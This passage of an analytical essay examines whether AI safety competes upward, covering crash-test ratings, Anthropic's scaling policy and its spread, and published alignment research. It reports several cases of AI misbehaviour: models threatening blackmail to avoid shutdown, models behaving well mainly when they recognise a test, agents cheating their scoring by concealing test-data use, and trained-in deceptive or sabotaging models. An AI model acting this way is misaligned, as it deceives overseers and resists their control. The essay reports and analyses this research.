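IIHS ratings improved even faster. The institute's 1995 test struck 40% of the car's front, as when a driver strays into the oncoming lane. The share of new vehicles earning the top rating, "good", rose from 24% in the 2000 model year to 86% in 2007. A 2005 study that Kahane cites found that in head-on crashes, drivers of good-rated cars were 74% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. Kahane does not estimate how many lives the ratings saved, because air bags and belts were improving at the same time.

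### The passenger side

In 2012 the IIHS introduced a harder test, the small overlap, in which only the outer quarter of the car's front hits the barrier at 40 mph. It imitates a collision with a tree or a pole, where the impact can miss the main structure that absorbs a frontal crash. The institute tested only the driver's side, because a car on the road always has a driver but not always a passenger. Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of them then earned a good rating.

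The institute then ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs (IIHS, *Small overlap gap*, 2016). All seven had good ratings for protecting the driver, but only one protected the passenger as well.

| Model | Rating the passenger side would earn | Passenger-side structure compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical |
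| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Similar |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Looked the same but gave way substantially more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Looked the same but gave way substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Visibly different; crushed inwards up to 10 inches further |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Visibly different; crushed inwards up to 13 inches further |

Toyota and Nissan had built the driver's and passenger's sides with visible differences. The RAV4's passenger door came open, and the pillar that holds the Rogue's door hinges tore off. Mazda and Subaru had probably used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side alone, a difference even an engineer could not see. The Encore instead lost its top rating because the dummy's head slid between two air bags.

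This looks very much like legibility bias, and another test strengthens the case. When IIHS ran its older, 40% overlap test on the passenger side of the RAV4, the car did well enough for a good rating. Countries that drive on the left put the driver on that side and run a similar test there, so a maker that sells worldwide has a reason to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and it had not been running it on the passenger side, where the RAV4 failed.

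The manufacturers may have been acting in good faith, since the institute had itself encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more vehicles quickly. Seven vehicles are also a small sample, and cars are never quite symmetrical, because the supports for the pedals and steering wheel can brace the driver's side. The tests did not show that passengers were worse off than before 2012. The makers seem to have improved the untested side less without weakening it, a milder outcome than in the earlier budget example, where hidden work shrank.

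The IIHS began to rate the passenger side in 2017, and a year later it required a good or acceptable result there for its highest award. FenderBender (2018) reported that five of the seven small SUVs in a new round of tests earned good ratings. The change is in the expected direction, though two small batches of cars are not a controlled comparison.

The institute later made its side-impact test more severe, and the pattern began again. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* reports that only one of 20 small SUVs from 2020–21 earned a good rating.

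### What carries over to AI

Car safety ratings support part of the argument for a race to the top. Once a trusted outsider measures a quality that buyers can't judge for themselves, companies compete on it and can improve quickly. But they improve what the outsider measures, so an AI company graded on its published policies and its refusals would have reason to work on those first. Outside groups already grade AI companies on safety, and their choice of what to grade could matter as much as the grades.

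Unlike a car, an AI model can behave well only when it is being tested. Car testers can also check whether their tests measure the right thing by comparing the results with real crashes. More than 21,000 people died in American cars and light trucks in 2012, and investigators record such deaths in enough detail to compare one car model with another. To find out whether the chest forces in its test predicted real deaths, NHTSA compared cars with good and bad scores in 125 fatal head-on collisions. Nobody could check a test for an AI model's concealed aims against catastrophes in this way, because catastrophes are too rare and too harmful for anyone to collect enough cases. Researchers can count smaller failures, such as a model lying about whether it has finished a task, but those are a good substitute only if they have the same causes as the catastrophes.

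## The spread of Anthropic's scaling policy to other companies

In 2023 AI companies faced no independent safety ratings like the crash ratings for cars, which worked because car makers didn't design the tests. Anthropic therefore wrote rules for itself and published them on 19 September as its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Other companies later published similar documents, and Anthropic's defenders often cite this as their best example of a race to the top.

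### How the first policy worked

Under the RSP, Anthropic promised to have stricter protections in place if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. It called the tiers of protection AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 required stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because safeguards were hard to specify for models several generations away.

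Under its scaling policy, Anthropic would stop if the necessary protections weren't ready in time. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

The promise had an exception from the start. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

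Anthropic mostly checked its own compliance. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses it found in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Outsiders would have struggled to discover these small lapses if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

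### Who followed, and when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the RSP |
| 26 September 2023 | METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, publishes a general description of such policies |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
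| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI publish frameworks around the time of the Paris summit |

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI did so in three months, but Google DeepMind took eight, which is long for "a few". By March 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with frameworks of this kind.

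In Seoul, the companies promised to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit. They also promised to define the level at which they would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Several signatories, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, missed the deadline, and xAI met it only with a draft.

### What rivals copied

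Most of the frameworks share the RSP's basic structure. They name dangerous abilities, set thresholds and describe tests to show when a model is approaching one. OpenAI's first version rated each risk from low to critical. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" and planned tests to give early warning of them.

The promise to stop also spread, though less evenly. OpenAI's first framework ruled out releasing a model whose risk remained high after safeguards, or further developing one whose risk remained critical. Google DeepMind said it would pause work if its safeguards weren't ready, but it also kept the option of taking further measures, such as more precise tests.

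The policy's security standards spread less than its other parts. No major rival adopted Anthropic's ASLs. When Google DeepMind recommended levels of protection against theft, it used a scale from RAND, an American research institute.

In a late 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had specified which AI abilities would lead them to pause development.

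Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best practices found in any of the 12 frameworks would score 52%. In a complete race to the top, every company would score close to that, but the companies had copied the frameworks' format much more readily than one another's best practices.

### Did Anthropic cause the spread?

The idea came partly from outside Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined the company, worked with METR in 2023 to develop scaling policies and pitch them to AI developers. Two companies with similar policies may therefore both have followed METR's advice. Anthropic's example probably still helped, because a policy is harder to dismiss as unworkable once a competitor has adopted it.

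Governments were also encouraging companies to adopt scaling policies. Before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and its guide to good practice included "responsible capability scaling". In the week before the summit, OpenAI announced that it was working on its own policy. The companies also expected regulation, since the EU was finishing its AI Act, and a voluntary framework was a way to influence the rules or prepare for them.

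The dates suggest that the summits mattered a great deal. Google DeepMind published its policy four days before Seoul, and four large companies published theirs within weeks of one another when the Seoul deadline arrived. If their main motive had been fear of looking less responsible than Anthropic, they would have had little reason to wait 17 months and then all publish at once.

A deadline explains when the companies published their frameworks but not what they wrote in them. Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the shared structure supports this. But the wording doesn't show how much of the influence was Anthropic's and how much was METR's, because both were promoting much the same design. Accounts from the people who drafted the rival frameworks would be better evidence.

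Other companies may also have adopted a more expensive practice. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says some other companies have since added similar ones. This would be stronger evidence than a published policy, since classifiers cost money to run and annoy customers when they block harmless questions. But Anthropic doesn't name the companies or show that they followed its lead.

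Most likely, Anthropic and METR supplied the template and governments got most of the industry to use it. That is real influence, but companies gained goodwill mainly from governments, rather than from recruits as in Amodei's interpretability story, and they could gain it by publishing a document.

### From company policy to law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all require or expect frontier companies to have frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund say the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for these rules. Anthropic counts this as a success, with good reason, because a company can abandon a voluntary policy whenever it likes, whereas California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

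Each company still writes most of the content. The European code goes furthest, since its signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This commitment resembles Anthropic's original RSP, but each company proposes its own definition of "acceptable".

Making a promise enforceable can also lead companies to promise less. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, while the RSP remains voluntary. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker document of this kind, and that the document has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports his criticism and Amodei's reply, which lists decisions that cost Anthropic money, including its support for SB 53. The reply is relevant to Anthropic's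 general record, but it doesn't explain why the enforceable document should be weaker.

### Permission to relax

By 2025 the three leading companies had all stated in writing that a competitor's behaviour could affect their own standards. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It said it would then press the American government to act.

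Google DeepMind followed in February 2025. It recommended some of its protections to the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than that competitor.

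Anthropic was first to adopt the exceptions as well as the thresholds, so its defenders can't credit it with every rival's thresholds while attributing every rival's exceptions to something else. The evidence that rivals copied Anthropic is equally ambiguous in both cases, though. METR had recommended such exceptions in 2023, because the world might become less safe if a cautious developer stopped while a reckless one continued.

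These clauses weaken each company's promise by making it depend partly on what the least careful competitor does. Players in the online race experiment similarly tended to copy a rival's unsafe choices. The clauses do at least require some explanation before a company relaxes its standards.

In other areas, rivals both loosened and tightened their frameworks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a main risk category in April 2025, but began to study whether models might deliberately hide their abilities. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation and said more about models that might resist human control.

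### How outsiders grade the companies

The best-known grades come from the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
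| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind narrowed the gap with Anthropic, as a race to the top should lead them to do. The institute changed its indicators and reviewers between editions, however, so a difference of half a grade means little. No company did well, and those at the bottom stayed there. What the institute calls existential safety includes plans for keeping control of systems at least as capable as humans, and it depends mostly on work that outsiders cannot see. No company scored above a D in this area in December 2025.

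Companies may also publish commitments without keeping them. Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had carried out the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 53%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so some may have had better security than their scores suggest.

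### Version 3.0

Anthropic had been trimming the RSP before the rewrite. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it removed all sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from users breaking its safeguards.

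Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made a much bigger change by removing the promise to pause. Anthropic's reason was that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that every company with such models be able to show that even groups backed by powerful states are unlikely to steal and misuse them. Anthropic itself promises to pursue research projects on "unprecedented" security, closely monitor its own AI development, test its models' alignment and publish reports on the results.

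Those Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are one of two additions meant to make up for the lost promise. They assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. The other addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals that Anthropic grades itself on.

Some of the policy's other promises depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with an extremely capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a much better protection at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

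Williams and Freund welcome the last of these as support for a race to the top. It is probably the most direct attempt any AI company has made to write the theory into its rules. But it applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence of what a rival has done, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information. A rival's published classifier results might provide that evidence, but safety work it keeps private probably wouldn't.

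### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic says the RSP made it build stronger safeguards, encouraged rivals to adopt frameworks and helped shape early laws. But it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade companies and governments to act together, and that mostly didn't happen. The thresholds were too vague. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

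Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, gave a more detailed defence. He thought the RSP had worked when its goals were ambitious but achievable. ASL-3 required many busy teams to cooperate on blocking weapons requests, and he believed Anthropic would not have achieved this without something like the RSP.

Karnofsky thought the higher levels had the opposite effect. People understood them to require protection against state-backed thieves, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. The policy thus gave Anthropic a strong reason to conclude that its models had not crossed the threshold, which is a bad incentive for a company that assesses its own risks.

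Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would impress anyone, and expected it to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and hire. He disagreed with Amodei's description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, because he thought some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he is right, a good example from Anthropic can't win those companies over, which seriously limits the race to the top.

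He still hoped companies would compete, but more on the quality of their risk reports and roadmaps than on the wording of their policies.

Critics mainly accused Anthropic of breaking trust. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had said the RSP tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Others said people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, and that he had never regarded a voluntary pause as a core aim of such policies. But he regretted that the first version of the RSP had given such a strong impression of unilateral commitments.

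The critics have the stronger argument. A company that benefits from a promise when dealing with recruits, regulators and others bears some responsibility for correcting people who take it too literally. Williams and Freund also find that Anthropic failed to correct the impression.

They view the policy itself more favourably. They disliked version 3.0 at first, but came to think that admitting the constraints was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't follow in practice. They value the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, though Anthropic still mostly grades itself. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. They also argue that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

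### The new policy in use

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company would "strongly consider" pausing even where no rule requires it. Other revisions strengthened outside oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps supervise the company, can now request external reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers.

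The Roadmap has produced some results. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with the outside hackers it pays to do the same. Anthropic considered the goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early. The work is useful, though it improves a safeguard that outsiders could already test.

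The Risk Reports also address hidden safety work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across all situations, but acknowledges that they might recognise tests more often than the company believes. An expert can challenge such an argument step by step, which is better than having to trust a company's assurances.

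METR did examine another part of the report, on the risks from AI that automates research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

That threshold is met, roughly, when AI is helping to double the speed of AI progress. Anthropic had revised the definition in April and again in July, when it decided that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the threshold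 appeared to have been crossed already.

Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, and Anthropic had invited METR voluntarily. But it means that openness about the most important risks can conflict with both safety and profit, so readers have to rely on METR's reputation as well as Anthropic's.

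Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the stock market filing, in which Anthropic based its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The declaration counts against the suspicion that Anthropic had redefined the threshold to avoid reaching it. Under the old policy, as Karnofsky described it, a very similar finding would have required protection against state-backed thieves or a pause, whereas the rewritten policy required the research projects, monitoring and reports that Anthropic had set for itself.

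Anthropic then slowed down anyway. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes the slowdown as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

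A delay of at least six weeks is substantial in an industry where, by Amodei's account, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. The delay supports Karnofsky's claim that dropping the promise didn't mean Anthropic would never pause. But unless a company promises a pause in advance, only the company knows what would trigger one, which makes it harder for rivals and governments to plan around.

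## Publishing alignment research to earn a reputation

Customers can't see some safety work, such as searching models for hidden goals, so a company that wants credit for it mostly has to publish it.

Publishing alignment research lets experts judge a company's safety work. A customer still can't tell whether Claude has concealed aims, but a researcher at a rival company can try the method on another model, and a recruit can decide whether the team is worth joining. Journalists and officials can then ask these people for their opinions. In the split-of-effort model, this is the hopeful case in which hidden work also earns a bigger reward. It depends on experts being able to check the findings, and on the most admired findings also being the most useful.

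### Reading what a model does not write

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They had built a tool, the Jacobian lens, that detects concepts a model is using but has not written down.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how small changes in h affect the words the model produces later, and averaged the result over many texts. The average is a matrix, J. The lens then scores every word in the model's vocabulary:

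word scores = U × norm(J × h)

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and U is the table the model uses to turn its final activity into words. A high score means the model is in a position to mention that word, even if it never does.

For example, the researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens picked up "spider" partway through, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, so the pattern helped produce the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that such patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones, Claude still wrote fluently but could do almost no multi-step reasoning.

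The lens could help detect concealed aims. Anthropic tried it on a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary requests, where the code looked unremarkable, the lens picked up "secretly" and "fraud". But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and it is unclear how well the lens would find an aim that nobody had planted.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, and published their responses as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One response is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He reproduced the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and said he would like to use the lens when auditing Google's Gemini models. He expected it to be moderately useful, mostly for suggesting explanations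 of odd behaviour, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

This is a serious outside check by a competitor with no reason to favor Anthropic. But a test on an open model can't confirm what Anthropic found inside Claude, whose weights outsiders can't download.

Much of the other attention focused on consciousness, because the paper compares Claude's internal patterns to a theory of how the human brain makes information consciously available. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory, called the finding a landmark in consciousness research. In *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*, Forrest and Caravello discussed it on a law firm's podcast. This attention helps Anthropic's reputation, but it has little to do with whether the lens would detect a dangerous model.

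### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic has also published unflattering results about its own models. In experiments it reported in June 2025, a model working as a company's email assistant discovered that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to shut the model down. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened blackmail in 96% of runs, and models from OpenAI and xAI did so in about 80%. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and said it knew of no such case in real use.

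Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later that year, never attempted blackmail in this scenario. Anthropic's researchers nevertheless used the lens to examine the model before it had written anything, and found "fake" and "fictional" among its active concepts. When they switched off the patterns linked to recognising a test and ran the scenario again, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

Anthropic concluded that the earlier good behaviour may have depended partly on the model recognising the test. The experiment isn't conclusive, because switching off parts of a model can disturb it in other ways, but it weakened a reassuring result that few outsiders would have known how to question. Anthropic also benefited from the follow-up because it publicised the lens, but a company interested only in looking safe would probably have stopped testing after the perfect score.

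### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some alignment research themselves. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known failures, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and could build on one another's attempts.

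The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

c = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's score on a test rises from 0.6 to 0.8, then c is 0.5, because the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests for each failure by taking their geometric mean, which multiplies the values and then takes a root. A method that scores 0.9 on two tests and 0 on a third therefore gets 0 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.6. This stops agents from winning by fixing only the easiest test.

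For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

That comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents still cost far less per hour, at about $4 compared with $150 for the humans.

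The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and others concealed their use of test data. The monitor that approved each method's code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have had the same blind spots as the agents.

Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests can measure. Several of these failures, such as hallucination and leaking private information, also bother paying customers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much other alignment research is too fuzzy to supervise well, so automated work could contain serious errors that neither humans nor agents notice. If so, automation makes measurable safety work much easier without doing the same for the rest. A company could then move its human researchers to the harder problems, or it could just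 do more of the measurable work.

### What gets published

Striking results get more attention than dull ones in every field, and companies that want a reputation have even more reason to prefer them. A finding that a model threatens blackmail makes the news, but a three-month search for deception that finds none probably won't.

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 meeting where Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, presented a plan to build a deceptive version of Claude with the secret goal of saying "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether standard training would remove that goal. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it would also be interesting if training always removed the deception. Hubinger agreed, but said that might only mean they hadn't tried hard enough to create it.

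His caveat explains why null results are hard to publish even when nobody wants to hide them. In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues reported that some hidden behaviours they had trained into models survived standard safety training, and the paper became one of Anthropic's best known. A finding that training had removed the behaviours would have been just as relevant to safety, but it probably would not have become as famous.

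AI companies do publish some null results. In March 2025 Nanda's team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, the method Anthropic had used to find millions of features inside Claude. A simpler technique was better at detecting harmful requests, so the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. It announced this in a blog post, an easy way to save other researchers some wasted effort.

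Companies keep some findings private because publishing them would help competitors or attackers. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research are one example, and details of how to get past a classifier would be another. Outsiders generally can't tell whether a company withheld a result because it was dangerous or embarrassing.

Published work can also mislead through safetywashing, which means presenting ordinary product or capability work as progress on safety. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared scores on popular safety tests with the general ability of dozens of models. Many safety scores rose closely with ability, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company could therefore appear to make progress on safety just by releasing a more capable model, though the study can't show that any company did this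 on purpose.

The automated-researcher study is less open to this objection because it compares the same model before and after a short round of training. But its check on general ability rejected only methods that made the model less capable, so the study doesn't completely rule out that greater ability produced some of the gains.

Concern for reputation may have improved the choice of research topics in at least one area. In 2024 Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022. They found few or none on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them, and doubted that companies would have much more reason to do such work later. Anthropic has since published a good deal of it. This is hidden safety work, but it also produces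 memorable stories, which may be part of why Anthropic published it.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

A company can also seek credit for hidden work by promising it resources. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute, or computing power, is usually what AI researchers are shortest of.

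OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received close to 20%. The company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Tech Brew cites a report in the *New Yorker* that the team got only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

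The promise was also too vague to check. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Even if OpenAI had kept its word, the team's share of the company's compute could have become tiny, because the promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If capacity then tripled every year, a team that received 5% of the 2023 amount annually would have had 5% of the company's compute in the first year and less than 0.2% in the fourth.

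Outsiders learned of the shortfall from people who had worked with the team. Employees can raise the chance that skimping is exposed, even on work that no customer sees, which affects the earlier calculation of when skimping is worthwhile. OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged such disclosures, since departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this and was changing the paperwork.

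The clearest penalty for OpenAI was the loss of researchers. Fortune (2024) lists Jan Hendrik Kirchner and co-founder John Schulman among those who left after Leike and Sutskever. Leike went on to lead alignment work at Anthropic, and Kirchner is an author of the automated-researcher study. This supports Amodei's view that companies compete for such people. But a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic doesn't increase the total amount of alignment research unless he gets more computing power there or OpenAI replaces him.

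### What the companies spend

Anthropic has published a more precise figure than OpenAI's promise. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed tracking how AI companies divide their computing power as one of three measures of what happens inside them, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

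| Company | Figure for safety or alignment | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Promise of 20% of the compute secured by that July, over four years | OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI, 2023–24 | About 1–2% for the Superalignment team | The *New Yorker*, cited by Tech Brew |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | About 6% of research and development compute in one week | Anthropic's own estimate |

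These percentages are shares of different things, and Anthropic's covers all safety work while OpenAI's concern a single team, so they don't show that Anthropic spends three times as much as OpenAI did. Readers also can't tell from a single total for safety how much went to hidden work, and one week may not be typical.

*Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (Business Today, 2026) reports that Anthropic called its estimate conservative and noted that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Business Today gives it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research, but *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives it as AI-led work's share of research compute. The 6% figure is safer to use.

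Figures in dollars would be more useful to investors. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports, based on Reuters' reading, that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research. The company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025. If 6% of that had gone to safety, it would have been about $440 million. The real amount was probably lower, since much of the budget must have gone to running Claude for customers, though salaries would add to it.

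None of this allows a ranking that includes Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic has suggested that other companies publish similar measurements, but admits that there is no standard way to make them. A ranking would need a standard method, because a company can otherwise raise its safety share by counting more of its work as safety.

### Who would pay for the work anyway

Apart from reputation, companies may fund alignment research because it makes their products more reliable, because it helps them hire, or because their leaders believe in it.

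Reliability explains the automated-researcher study fairly well. A business that uses Claude to read its email wants a model that ignores malicious instructions hidden in a message. The study also had a more direct use. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored close to the released one on the ten failures. A company might pay for that result even if it had no interest in its reputation for safety.

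The blackmail follow-up is harder to explain this way, because customers had no complaint about a model that never attempted blackmail. Anthropic's leaders and researchers may simply have wanted to know the answer. The plan for a deceptive Claude shows that the company was asking such questions in 2023, when its business was still small.

However, people who believe in alignment research also need the power to get resources for it. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people, who presumably believed in their work, but its sources told Kahn that only Sutskever had enough influence to argue successfully for its computing power. At Anthropic, the founders have that influence. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven of them have 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, while a separate trust elects a majority of the board. Investors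 therefore can't easily replace them with people who care less about alignment.

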